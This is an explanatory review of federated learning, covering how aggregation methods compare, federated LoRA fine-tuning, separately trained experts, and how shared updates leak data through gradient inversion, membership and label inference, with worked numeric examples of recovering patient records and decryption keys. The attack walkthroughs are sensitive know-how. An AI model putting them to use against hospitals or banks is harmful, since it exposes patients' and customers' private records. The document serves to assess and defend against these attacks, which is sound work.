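HarmoFL adjusts the images so that those from different scanners look more alike. SplitFed splits the network so that each silo runs the first layers and the server runs the rest. Unlike in FedAvg, the server receives intermediate results computed from individual records. SplitFed coped well on the X-rays, but its score fell from 50% to 37% on breast tissue.

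FedProx's 16-point lead on the blood cell data disappeared when the labels were unevenly distributed, although FedProx is meant for that condition. The FedBN result is less informative, because a Dirichlet split does not reproduce the differences between scanners that FedBN is meant to handle.

### Do newer methods beat a well-tuned FedAvg?

Newer methods sometimes perform better, but not reliably enough to choose one in advance. Mao and colleagues recommend a method called FedAU for very uneven data. Its score rose from 94% on evenly divided colon images to 99% on unevenly divided ones, but fell from 82% to 68% on abdominal images. FedAU adjusts each client's weight according to how often it has taken part. If all five clients took part in every round, FedAU had almost nothing to adjust, so these large changes in score may come from chance or software details.

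The benchmark also used the same learning rate and batch size (the number of records used for each training step) for every method. This made the comparison uniform but left every method, including FedAvg, untuned. In a separate test on skin images, reducing FedAvg's batch size from 256 to 16 raised its accuracy from 75.0% to 78.75%. In another comparison on the same collection, the best of eleven methods scored 79.45% and FedAvg, with a batch size of 128, scored 77.55%. The two tests may have divided the data differently, but changing the batch size had about twice the effect of changing the method.

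Some newer methods also take longer to train than FedAvg. On the skin images, FedAvg converged in 0.96 hours, HarmoFL in 1.60 and FedNP in 3.61. On the abdominal images, FedAvg took 2.9 hours and FedALA, which mixes the joint model with each client's previous one, took 7. All of these methods ran on one server, so the times exclude network delays between hospitals.

Papers that introduce a method usually report a clearer advantage for it. For example, *FedPBS* (AbouNassar, Elshall and Abdulah, 2026) applies FedProx's pull only to clients that train on small batches. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2, it reports 65.7% on CIFAR-10 against 61.7% for FedProx, and 94.0% against 91.8% on a dataset of human movements. These leads may be real, but results on two artificially divided datasets are weak evidence of how the method would perform for hospitals or banks. FedProx also led in its early tests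 but has no consistent advantage in the later benchmarks.

A consortium would do well to start with FedAvg and tune its learning rate, batch size and number of local steps. FedAdam and FedProx with a small μ are easy to try next, since neither adds communication. SCAFFOLD is worth trying if every silo takes part in every round and someone watches for a collapse in accuracy.

### Fine-tuning large models

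Organisations increasingly want to adapt an existing large model rather than train one from scratch. Sending billions of weights back and forth takes a lot of bandwidth, so they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full change has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

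The obvious federated version is to average the silos' B matrices and A matrices separately. But this gives the wrong change, because the product of two averages is not the average of the products. A case where B and A are single numbers shows the problem:

| | B | A | Change, B × A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Silo 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of each column | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Both silos want a change of 3, but the averaged factors produce 2 × 2 = 4. For two silos the general result is

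¼ (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂) instead of ½ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

The terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ combine one silo's B with the other's A, although the two were not trained together. *PreLort* (2026) also derives these cross terms for averages weighted by record counts, as in FedAvg, so this weighting leaves the same error. The error accumulates from round to round and harms convergence, according to *CFLoRA* (2026).

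The coordinator could multiply each pair first and average the products. The difficulty is that the average no longer has a low rank: with ten silos and rank 8, the rank can reach 80. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) therefore objects that the result cannot be split back into B and A for the next round. Researchers have found at least three ways round this:

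- **Approximate the average.** *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) describes averaging the products and keeping only the strongest components, so that the result has the original rank. This loses some information.
- **Store the error elsewhere.** In *FedEx-LoRA* (2024), the coordinator averages the factors separately and adds the difference to the frozen weights. In the example above, it would add −1 to W₀, so the total change is 4 − 1 = 3. The average is then exact, but the silos must also receive the correction.
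- **Train one factor at a time.** *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) proposes alternating between the two. While every silo has the same A and trains only B, averaging the B matrices gives exactly the right product.

### Separately trained experts

FlexOlmo avoids repeated averaging altogether. Each data owner trains a module on its own, and a final model combines the modules. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built it as a "mixture of experts", a language model in which each layer contains several alternative blocks and a router that chooses which ones process each token, a word or part of a word. It works as follows:

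1. Every owner receives the same public model, with 7 billion weights.
2. The owner copies the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and trains the copy on its own data. The original blocks and the rest of the public model stay frozen alongside.
3. The owner also learns a vector that represents its kind of text, starting from an average over sample documents.
4. The owners hand over their blocks and vectors. The router compares each token with the vectors and activates the experts that match best.

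Training the experts with the same frozen public model keeps them compatible. In a test with four experts, including the public one, the average score was 46.7 when the experts trained with the public model and 38.8 when they trained without it. Both scores are from before an optional extra stage of router training on public text.

With that extra stage, the four-expert model scored 47.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. The larger version, with seven owners, averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separate models. On these averages, the two versions improved on the public model by about 30% and 24%, less than the 41% in the paper's abstract.

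An owner can later withdraw by removing its expert, without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. Sharing an expert still carries some privacy risk. Shi and colleagues could extract 0.7% of a sample of mathematical documents from the combined model, against 0.1% from a public model that had never trained on them.

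The "closed" datasets in these experiments were simulated and covered subjects that a router can easily tell apart, such as code, news and mathematics. A router may have much more trouble with ten hospitals that hold similar records, which the experiments did not test. The combined model is also large, with 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active for each token.

In a follow-up paper, *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that freezing all the shared layers works poorly in the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and reason. They instead let each expert change those layers, then averaged the layers across experts. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 from retraining on all the data. But their router needed a sample of training data from every domain, so organisations that cannot share any records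 could not use the method unchanged.

### When one shared model is the wrong goal

None of the drift corrections helps when the organisations need different answers. If two banks define fraud differently, SCAFFOLD will only converge more accurately to a compromise that suits neither. The banks can agree on a definition, or share the model's lower layers and keep separate final layers, as in FedPer.

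Silos can also do worse with a joint model than with personal models when their labels don't conflict. In the two-silo example, silo A's loss is 32 and silo B's is 8 at the joint optimum. Ditto with λ = 1 moves silo A's personal model to 4, where its loss is 8, and silo B's to 9.6, where its loss is 0.3.

The silos in the example would do even better training alone, with a loss of 0, but only because the example assumes that each silo knows its own loss exactly. A hospital with 200 patients can only estimate its loss, and its local model partly fits chance features of those 200 cases. Pulling the local model towards the joint model reduces that error but adds some bias. A large hospital needs less of a pull, so one value of λ may not suit every silo. Each silo can choose its own value by testing several on records it has kept out of training.

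Clustering makes sense when there are real groups, such as children's and adult hospitals. In a small consortium, the groups soon become too small to be useful. If ten hospitals form four groups of two or three, each hospital has only one or two partners. A hospital alone in its group trains only on its own data.

Personalisation also assumes that the model's users are the organisations that trained it. A clinic that joins later with no labelled records cannot personalise the model. A consortium that wants to serve such clinics still needs a good shared model. The fairest test of that model is to train it without one silo's data and measure its accuracy on that silo.

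## What can be learned about the data from a shared update?

An update can reveal anything from how common a disease is at a hospital to the complete records of individual patients. How much it reveals depends mainly on the type of data and model, how many records and training steps went into the update, and whether the coordinator follows the protocol. Under some conditions, researchers have recovered whole tables of records exactly, but photographs are much harder to recover from a modern image network.

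Two systematic reviews from the same 2025 security conference, both titled *SoK*, disagree about the danger of attacks that reconstruct training data from shared updates. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) count them among the most critical threats to federated learning. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude that they are limited, fragile and easy to defend against.

### Recovering one record by division

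The simplest case is a linear layer, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. With three inputs and one output, it computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to z. Raising w₁ slightly raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is δx₁. The same goes for the other weights. Raising b raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for b is simply δ. For one record x, then:

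weight gradient = δ · x

bias gradient = δ

When a linear model is trained on a single record x, the gradient is δx for the weights and δ for the bias, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly, provided δ is not zero. Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, aged 63, with sex coded as 1 and a blood pressure of 140, and δ is 0.2. The weight gradients are then 12.6, 0.2 and 28, and anyone who sees these gradients can divide them by the bias gradient of 0.2 to recover the patient's record.

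| | Age | Sex | Blood pressure | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | 63 | 1 | 140 | |
| Gradient | 12.6 | 0.2 | 28 | 0.2 |
| Gradient ÷ 0.2 | 63 | 1 | 140 | |

The coordinator can read δ from the update, so it doesn't need to know the patient's outcome or the model's prediction. Hospitals often rescale their values before training, but they have to agree on a common scale, which the coordinator may know.

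### How a batch mixes records

A silo normally averages the gradients from a batch of records. If the batch also includes a second patient with values (45, 0, 120) and δ = 0.3, the averaged weight gradient is (13.05, 0.1, 32) and the averaged bias gradient is 0.25. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (52.2, 0.4, 128), a blend of 40% of the first patient and 60% of the second. The sex code of 0.4 shows that this is not a real record.

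The blend can also fall outside the range of the data. If the model's prediction is too high for one patient and too low for the other, their δs have opposite signs. With a δ of −0.1 for the second patient, division gives (81, 2, 160), which is twice the first record minus the second. The shares still add up to one, as they always do, and Bouros and Liavas (2026) use this rule in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* to narrow the search for the original inputs.

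Logistic regression has only one output, so a batch is fairly well hidden in a single gradient. A hospital with 1,000 patients and 20 values for each would send 21 numbers, far too few to determine the 20,000 unknown patient values. Later rounds give the coordinator more equations, since the weights have changed.

A neural network's first layer may have a thousand outputs, or neurons, each with its own δ for each record. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero, so a record whose output is negative at a neuron contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch has a positive output at a neuron, division recovers that record exactly, however large the batch is.

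Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found that each recovered record can expose others. Suppose one neuron responds only to the first patient above and another responds to both. The coordinator can recover the first patient's record from the first neuron. Because it has the model, it can then work out what that patient contributed to the second neuron and subtract it. What remains is (6.75, 0, 18) for the weights and 0.15 for the bias, which gives the second patient's record, (45, 0, 120).

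The test used a coordinator that follows the protocol and a network with 1,000 first-layer neurons. The table shows the percentage of records recovered exactly from one gradient.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| Smartphone movement data | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
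| Handwritten digits | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The paper's headline range of 94–100% recovery at batch sizes up to 128 holds for only two of the eight datasets. The network also had only two layers and random, untrained weights, and the client took a single training step. Still, the attack is passive and works on batches that many people would consider large enough to be safe.

The attack recovered unusual records first, because they activate neurons that few other records activate. If the same pattern holds in medicine, patients with rare conditions would be more exposed than typical patients.

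### Searching for data that reproduce the update

Images usually pass through several layers before reaching a fully connected one, so simple division does not return the original picture. *Gradient inversion* more often means a search. The attacker starts with a guess, such as random noise, and computes the gradient it would produce. The attacker then adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the one the silo sent, and repeats this many times. In symbols, the search looks for the data x and labels y that minimise

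d(∇L(x, y), g) + α R(x)

where g is the observed gradient, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient from the guess, and d measures the distance between them. R is an optional penalty for implausible data, and α sets its strength.

Recovering data from a gradient is difficult mainly because different data can produce the same gradient. The earlier one-weight model predicts days in hospital as w times a severity score x. If the loss is ½(wx − y)², the gradient is (wx − y)x. With w = 2, a patient with a score of 4 who stayed 3 days gives (8 − 3) × 4 = 20. So does a patient with a score of 5 who stayed 6 days, and one with a score of 10 who stayed 18. A large network gives many more equations, one for each weight's gradient, but an image also contains many more unknowns, and each extra image in the batch adds as many again.

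Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this kind of attack in 2019 and demonstrated it mainly on small, simple networks. In 2020, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues recovered larger images from deeper networks. They compared the directions of the two gradients rather than their exact values, and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Hoseini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the basic objective has hardly changed since then.

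Much of the later work adds knowledge about what the data should look like. An attacker with an image generator can search for the short code that the generator turns into a picture, which leaves far fewer unknowns than searching over pixels. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies this approach to image models fine-tuned with LoRA, so sending only small updates is not a reliable protection. However, a generator can produce a convincing picture of the wrong thing, such as a natural-looking chest scan that belongs to no patient. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between realism and faithfulness.

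Several local steps make the search harder because, under FedAvg, the coordinator sees a silo's weights only at the start and end of the round and has to account for all the steps in between. It can roughly estimate the average gradient by dividing the total change by the learning rate and the number of steps. This works best when the weights have barely moved. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) nevertheless recovered small images after several passes over the local data.

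A choice that improves accuracy can therefore weaken privacy. In the two-silo example, one local step per round avoided the error caused by drift, but single-step updates are also the easiest to invert.

Du and colleagues proved that reconstruction gets harder as the number of local updates grows, and found that the attacks they tested worked only early in training. The second finding offers limited reassurance to a silo that trains a model from scratch, because the coordinator also receives the updates from the early rounds.

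### When the coordinator alters the model

The attacks so far are passive, in the terminology of *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), meaning that an honest-but-curious coordinator can carry them out. In an active attack, a malicious coordinator can choose model weights that keep the records separate in the gradient, so the attack depends much less on luck or small batches.

One such attack gives every first-layer neuron the same weights but a different threshold. Each record then has one score, and a neuron responds only if that score exceeds its threshold. Suppose one neuron responds to scores above 40 and the next to scores above 50. After rescaling, the difference between their gradients contains only records with scores between 40 and 50. If there is one such record, the coordinator recovers it by division. If there are several, the coordinator splits that range more finely in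 the next round.

In earlier versions of this attack, the coordinator could not tell a real record from a blend of two. After four rounds, one version had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones. People can often spot a false image, but a false row in a table of incomes looks much like a real one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a mathematical test. The coordinator changes the later weights between rounds, which changes the proportions in any remaining blend. It then checks whether the new, finer measurements can be combined to reproduce the old one. If they can, each new measurement almost certainly contains a single record.

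Diana and colleagues tried this on census records from California, using a three-layer network that predicted income. When the client sent one gradient per round, computed over all its data, the attack recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds, with no false ones. It could also recover the incomes.

With several local steps, the attack became less accurate but still worked. The client now had 1,024 records and the coordinator had 30 rounds.

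| Local training per round | Local steps | Records recovered | False records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes, batches of 512 | 4 | 84% | 116 |
| 1 pass, batches of 128 | 8 | 55% | 18 |
| 5 passes, batches of 256 | 20 | 39% | 68 |
| 5 passes, batches of 128 | 40 | 25% | 27 |

The learning rate in this test was only 0.0001, so the weights moved very little during local training. A more typical rate would probably protect more of the records.

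Recovering an image takes an extra stage, because division at a later layer returns the numbers entering that layer, not the picture. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, set the earlier weights so that these numbers preserve much of the image, then look for the simplest picture consistent with the numbers. This works because natural images can be described with relatively few numbers, which is also why they compress well. The attack changes the weights but not the network's architecture, which the silos would have agreed in advance.

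The quality of the reconstructed images was measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. At 20 decibels the typical pixel error is 10% of the brightness range, and at 40 it is 1%. With four-layer convolutional networks, the attack scored 121 decibels on skin lesion images in batches of 32, which is practically a perfect copy, and 38 in batches of 256. On images of lung and colon tissue, it scored 107 in batches of 32 and 33 in batches of 256. Differences between silos offered little protection. On small photographs in batches of 32, the attack stayed strong when each client had only a few classes.

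Du and colleagues consider the assumption of a malicious coordinator excessive, because large changes to a model are conspicuous. *Hear No Evil* (2025) disputes that these attacks are insurmountable and proposes a statistical check of the weights before local training begins, though someone at each hospital has to run it. Gong and colleagues point out that an intruder who briefly gains control of the server could carry out the same attack, even if the coordinator's operator is honest.

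### Learning about people without reconstructing their records

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can be as harmful as learning the record's contents. If a model was trained only on patients from an HIV clinic, membership reveals the diagnosis.

The formula for the linear layer shows one way a shared update can reveal information about a patient. Suppose a column contains 1 for patients with a certain rare disease and 0 for everyone else, and the hospital feeds those values in unchanged. The gradient for that column is the average of δ times the value. It is exactly zero if no patient in the batch has the disease, so a nonzero gradient means that at least one does. Someone who knows that the region has only one such patient then learns which hospital treats them, whatever the batch size.

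An attacker can also test a finished model, which often has a lower loss on records it was trained on than on similar new ones. Membership inference is therefore not limited to the coordinator.

*Property inference* means learning something about the data that the model was not meant to predict. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) gives the example of whether the people in the training images wear glasses. For a bank, the property might be the share of its customers who are behind on their loans, which could be useful to a competitor even if no individual record leaked.

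Label skew is especially easy to see. In a standard classifier, the bias gradient for a class in the last layer is

average predicted probability of the class − its actual share of the records

Suppose a new model gives every image a 50% probability of showing a tumour. At a cancer centre where 70% of the images show one, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. At a district hospital where 5% show one, it is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. A coordinator that knows the average prediction can subtract each hospital's gradient from it to calculate the exact share of that hospital's images that show a tumour. Later in training, or after several local steps, the coordinator has to estimate the average prediction.

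According to Du and colleagues, published attacks can recover which classes are present and how many records each has, even when the update covers several batches. These counts are more informative the more a silo differs from the others, and may reveal a hospital's specialism or a bank's fraud rate. Knowing the labels also makes the records easier to reconstruct.

### Do the attacks work in realistic training?

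Valadi and colleagues argue that the danger has been exaggerated for images. The question matters in practice because a Swedish hospital project was not extended after the regulator raised the risk of inversion. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they tested five modern image networks on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The coordinator followed the protocol, but the conditions made inversion easier: one image per update, a known label and no dropout (a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training).

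Only Swin-T's updates yielded reconstructions with recognisable structure, and that structure was partial. When the batch grew from one image to two, its reconstructions were almost entirely noise. The other four networks yielded noise or at most vague colours. Images were also hard to reconstruct from the updates of YOLOv8-nano, an object-detection model, until the researchers simplified its architecture and computed the update in the mode normally used for making predictions. That mode fixes the normalisation statistics, which makes reconstruction easier.

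To see whether a better starting guess would help, they gave the attacker a noisy copy of the true image. On small photographs, the attack recovered meaningful content from three of the networks only when at least 40% of the pixels were already correct. Sometimes the search found a picture that matched the gradient better but looked less like the original. They take this as evidence that the gradients do not contain enough usable information.

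This is strong evidence about the attacks they tried, but it cannot rule out that other attacks would succeed. The experiments also used everyday photographs rather than medical scans. Scans of the same body part closely resemble one another, which gives an attacker a better starting point. Valadi and colleagues mention an earlier attack with strong results on MRI scans, and attribute its success to this kind of shared structure. Older networks were also less consistent. One version of ResNet-18 leaked images during normal training, while another, which differed mainly in the placement of its normalisation layers, did not.

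Four of the six researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software and benefits if customers consider it safe. The team published its attack code, so others can check the result.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. They argue that earlier attacks failed because of poor gradient matching, not because the data were safe. Their method, FedLeak, matches only part of the gradient and adds a term to steady the search. They report high-fidelity reconstructions under conditions drawn from the research literature and industry practice.

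Gong and colleagues ran FedLeak on a four-layer convolutional network as one of their comparisons. With batches of 32 and 64 images, its copies scored between 15 and 22 decibels, a typical pixel error of roughly 8–17%. With batches of 256, it produced no meaningful images. The results on the smaller batches support the claim that passive attacks can work on more than one or two images, but the copies were much rougher than those from an active attack.

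| Test | Data and model | Records per update | Local steps | Coordinator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Photographs, modern networks | 1 or 2 | 1 | Follows the protocol | Partial recovery from one network, with one image |
| FedLeak, run by Gong and colleagues | Images, four-layer network | 32 to 256 | 1 | Follows the protocol | Rough images at 32 and 64, none at 256 |
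| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Images and sensor data, untrained two-layer network | 64 to 1,024 | 1 | Follows the protocol | Exact records, usually far fewer above 128 |
| Gong and colleagues | Images, four-layer network | 32 to 256 | 1 | Alters the weights | Close copies |
| Diana and colleagues | Income table, three-layer network | 2,048 | 1 | Alters the weights | Every record, over 11 rounds |
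| Diana and colleagues | Income table, three-layer network | 1,024 | 2 to 40 | Alters the weights | 25–84% of records, over 30 rounds |

Most of these results are compatible. Valadi and colleagues exclude coordinators that alter the model, so the two active attacks do not contradict their findings. They also agree that simple networks can leak, which is consistent with the exact recovery of records from an untrained two-layer network. That recovery does show that a large batch is not enough to protect records in every kind of network.

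Valadi's and Fan's findings conflict, even though both studies assume an honest-but-curious coordinator, use images, and describe their conditions as realistic. The choice of network may explain part of the difference, and resolution may also matter. Gong and colleagues give 14,784 as the number of values in an ImageNet image, compared with about 150,000 at the size Valadi and colleagues used. But Valadi and colleagues based their attack on the 2020 objective, without FedLeak's changes. Running FedLeak on Valadi's five networks, at full resolution and with the same batch sizes, would directly test whether the networks resist inversion or the older attack was too weak.

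The evidence is less reassuring for tabular data, because the values often go straight into a fully connected layer. But the most complete recovery required an altered model. According to Diana and colleagues, an earlier passive attack on tabular data produced noisy, incomplete records and worked poorly on large batches. The exact passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi does not yet extend to FedAvg. The published tests therefore do not cover a hospital that trains a small network for many local steps on several hundred patients, with an honest-but-curious coordinator.

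## What does encrypting the updates protect?

Most of the attacks in the previous section start from a single silo's update. Encryption can hide that update from the coordinator, but only if the coordinator cannot decrypt it. "Encrypted updates" can mean four things, which differ in who can read what.

| Protection | How it works | Who can read one silo's update | Who can read the sum | Who can read the final model |
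|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | The silo encrypts its update for the journey, and the coordinator decrypts it on arrival | The silo and the coordinator | The coordinator and the silos | The coordinator and the silos |
| Secure aggregation with masks | The silos add random numbers that cancel out in the total | Only the silo | The coordinator and the silos | The coordinator and the silos |
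| Homomorphic encryption | The coordinator adds up the encrypted updates without decrypting them | Only the silo, unless someone misuses a key | Whoever can decrypt it, usually the silos | The silos, and the coordinator if they share it |
| Trusted hardware | A sealed-off part of the coordinator's processor decrypts and averages the updates | The silo and the program in the sealed area | That program and whoever receives its output | Whoever receives the program's output |

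The entries assume that nobody colludes. The coordinator has access to the sum partly for historical reasons, according to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026). Secure aggregation began with sensor networks, where a central collector needed the total. In a group of hospitals, the hospitals need the joint model, and the coordinator can do its job without seeing it.

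### Encryption in transit

Ordinary encrypted connections, like those between a browser and a bank's website, protect updates from outsiders on the network, but the coordinator can still read them because it has the key.

*EnDuSecFed* (Shrimali, Gajjar and colleagues, 2026) overstates what this kind of encryption can do. Its system for hospitals uses Fernet, a ready-made encryption method from a Python software library, which the paper wrongly says "allows secure calculations on encrypted data". Fernet is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. Each message also carries a tag that exposes tampering, so if a coordinator added two Fernet messages together, the result would fail the check and would not decrypt.

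In the paper's system, the server creates the key, gives a copy to every hospital and decrypts each update before averaging. An honest-but-curious server can therefore read every update, just as in plain FedAvg. Any hospital that intercepts another's message can also decrypt it with the shared key, although the paper lists resistance to colluding hospitals as a benefit. The design protects updates only from people without the key, and an ordinary encrypted connection already provides that protection.

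### Masks that cancel out

With secure aggregation, the coordinator receives numbers that are meaningless individually but add up to the correct total. Suppose silos A, B and C have the updates 5, 7 and 3. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 10 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. One silo in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Silo | Update | Masks | Number sent |
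|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +10 + 4 | 19 |
| B | 7 | −10 + 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −4 − 6 | −7 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The coordinator sees 19, 3 and −7, and learns only that the updates add up to 15. To compute the weighted average in FedAvg, each silo first multiplies its model weights by its number of records, and the coordinator divides the sum by the total number of records.

Small masks like these would still leak some information, because a very large message would suggest a large update. Real protocols therefore use numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 99 and then start again, −7 becomes 93. When the masks are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is each message, whatever the update was.

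An update with millions of weights needs millions of masks for each pair of silos. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to avoid sending them all. Each pair agrees on one short secret number, and both members use it to generate the same long list of random numbers.

The extra traffic is modest. With 1,024 phones each sending about a million 16-bit numbers, the protocol needed 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unprotected. Most of the increase comes from sending each number in 26 bits instead of 16, so that the sum across all the phones fits. Ten organisations would need only 20 bits per number, 25% more than the original 16.

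### When a silo drops out

If a silo fails partway through a round, its masks no longer cancel. Suppose C agrees on its masks and then goes offline before sending anything. The coordinator gets 19 + 3 = 22, although the updates of A and B add up to 12. The extra 10 is the sum of the masks that A and B share with C, 4 and 6.

Bonawitz and colleagues prepare for this with *secret sharing*, which splits a secret into pieces so that any t of them can reconstruct it, but fewer than t reveal nothing. At the start of the round, every silo splits the key it uses to generate its masks and distributes the pieces among the silos. If C drops out, the others send the coordinator their pieces of C's key. The coordinator then recalculates the 4 and the 6 and subtracts them.

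This can expose C's update if C was only slow. When its −7 arrives, the coordinator can remove the pair masks and get −7 + 4 + 6 = 3, which is C's update. Each silo therefore adds a private mask too, and distributes pieces of it. If C's private mask is 8, C sends 1 instead of −7, and removing the pair masks gives 11, which is C's update with the private mask still added.

The coordinator requests pieces of the private mask for each silo that reported, and pieces of the pair-mask key for each silo that dropped out. The other silos never hand over both kinds of piece for the same silo.

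A malicious coordinator could still collect pieces of both secrets by telling A that C had dropped out and telling B that C had not. In a stronger version of the protocol, the silos prevent this by signing the list of survivors and checking one another's signatures before they release anything.

A higher t protects against more colluding silos but tolerates fewer dropouts. If ten silos set t to 7, the round can survive three dropouts, and a coordinator colluding with six silos learns only the sum of the other silos' updates. If it colludes with seven, it could reconstruct every silo's masks. A small consortium whose members are nearly always online can choose a high t and repeat the occasional failed round.

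### Two silos cannot hide from each other

Secure aggregation does not protect two silos from one another. If A and B are the only participants, the sum is 12, and A can subtract its own 5 to learn that B sent 7. B can do the same to A. The coordinator still learns only the sum, unless A or B helps it.

The same happens in a group of any size when all but one of the silos collude. In the first section, hospitals A and B used this subtraction to find the weight that hospital C had sent. Better encryption cannot prevent this leak, because the colluders need only the result and their own contributions. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues treat it as inherent in computing an average.

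A group of three also becomes a group of two if one member drops out. The software can refuse to release a sum with fewer than, say, four contributors, but that stops training whenever too few silos are available.

### Adding up encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, the coordinator adds up encrypted updates and returns an encrypted total. The CKKS scheme suits model weights because it works with approximate decimal numbers. It adds a little random noise during encryption for security, and *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* explains that the scheme treats this noise as part of the rounding error.

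The three hospitals from the first section illustrate the steps. Their weighted contributions were 1.20, 0.57 and 0.60, which add up to the correct joint weight of 2.37. The hospitals share a secret key, s = 3, which the coordinator does not have. In all the arithmetic, numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach 10,000.

1. Each hospital multiplies its contribution by a scale, here 1,000, and rounds it to a whole number.
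2. It adds a small random noise.
3. It picks a random number a and subtracts a × s.
4. It sends the coordinator the result, b, together with a.
5. The coordinator adds up the b's and the a's separately, and sends both totals back.
6. The hospitals calculate (total of b) + s × (total of a), then divide by 1,000.

| Hospital | Scaled contribution | Noise | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | +2 | 4,321 | 8,239 |
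| B | 570 | −1 | 2,750 | 2,319 |
| C | 600 | +1 | 6,108 | 2,277 |
| Total | 2,370 | +2 | 3,179 | 2,835 |

Decryption gives 2,835 + 3 × 3,179 = 12,372, which becomes 2,372 on the 10,000-number circle. The joint weight is therefore 2.372 instead of 2.37. A scale of a million, on a larger circle, would reduce the error from 0.002 to 0.000002. In one real configuration for 32 silos, with a scale of about a trillion, the error in the sum is below one billionth, which is far too small to matter in training.

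Anyone could guess a key like 3. The real scheme replaces each of these numbers with a list of thousands, which makes the key practically impossible to find. In many versions, a silo encrypts with a public key and needs the secret key only to decrypt.

Encryption makes the messages larger because each hospital sends two long numbers, a and b, for every short one. A larger scale also needs a larger circle, and therefore longer numbers. Packing greatly reduces the added size, since one encrypted message can hold thousands of weights. Standard CKKS packing, which also allows multiplication, fits only half as many weights as a scheme that just adds.

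### Who holds the decryption key

Sharing one key among all the silos works only if no silo cooperates with the coordinator. Suppose the coordinator passes hospital C's message, 2,277 and 6,108, to hospital A. A calculates 2,277 + 3 × 6,108 = 20,601, which becomes 601, so C contributed 0.601. Dividing by C's share of the records, 0.2, gives 3.005, almost exactly the weight C was trying to hide.

A hospital that intercepts C's message can do the same without the coordinator's help, so each silo also needs a private channel to the coordinator. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues still consider a single key the simplest and most efficient choice when the channels are private and nobody colludes.

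A less obvious danger arises if the silos send the decrypted result back to the coordinator. The coordinator already knows the totals 2,835 and 3,179. If it also receives 2.372, noise included, it can solve

2,835 + 3,179 × s = 2,372

on the circle of 10,000 numbers, and the only solution is s = 3. It can then decrypt every update it has stored. The real calculation involves far more numbers but uses the same kind of algebra. Cryptographers long thought that only approximate schemes such as CKKS had this weakness, but attacks published in 2024 also recover keys from exact schemes if decryption sometimes fails. The usual remedy is to add more noise before anyone releases the result.

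### Splitting the key

*Threshold* schemes divide the decryption key so that no silo has all of it. Each silo creates its own secret part, and together the silos produce a public key that anyone can use to encrypt. To decrypt the total, every silo applies its part and releases a partial result. Combining the partial results reveals the total, but a coordinator working with one corrupt silo can no longer decrypt an individual silo's update.

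The partial results could leak information about the key, so each silo must mask its partial result with very large noise. At the usual security level, the typical size of this noise is 2⁶⁴ times that of the noise already in the encrypted total. The numbers must be much longer to leave room for it, which makes the messages larger and the decryption slower.

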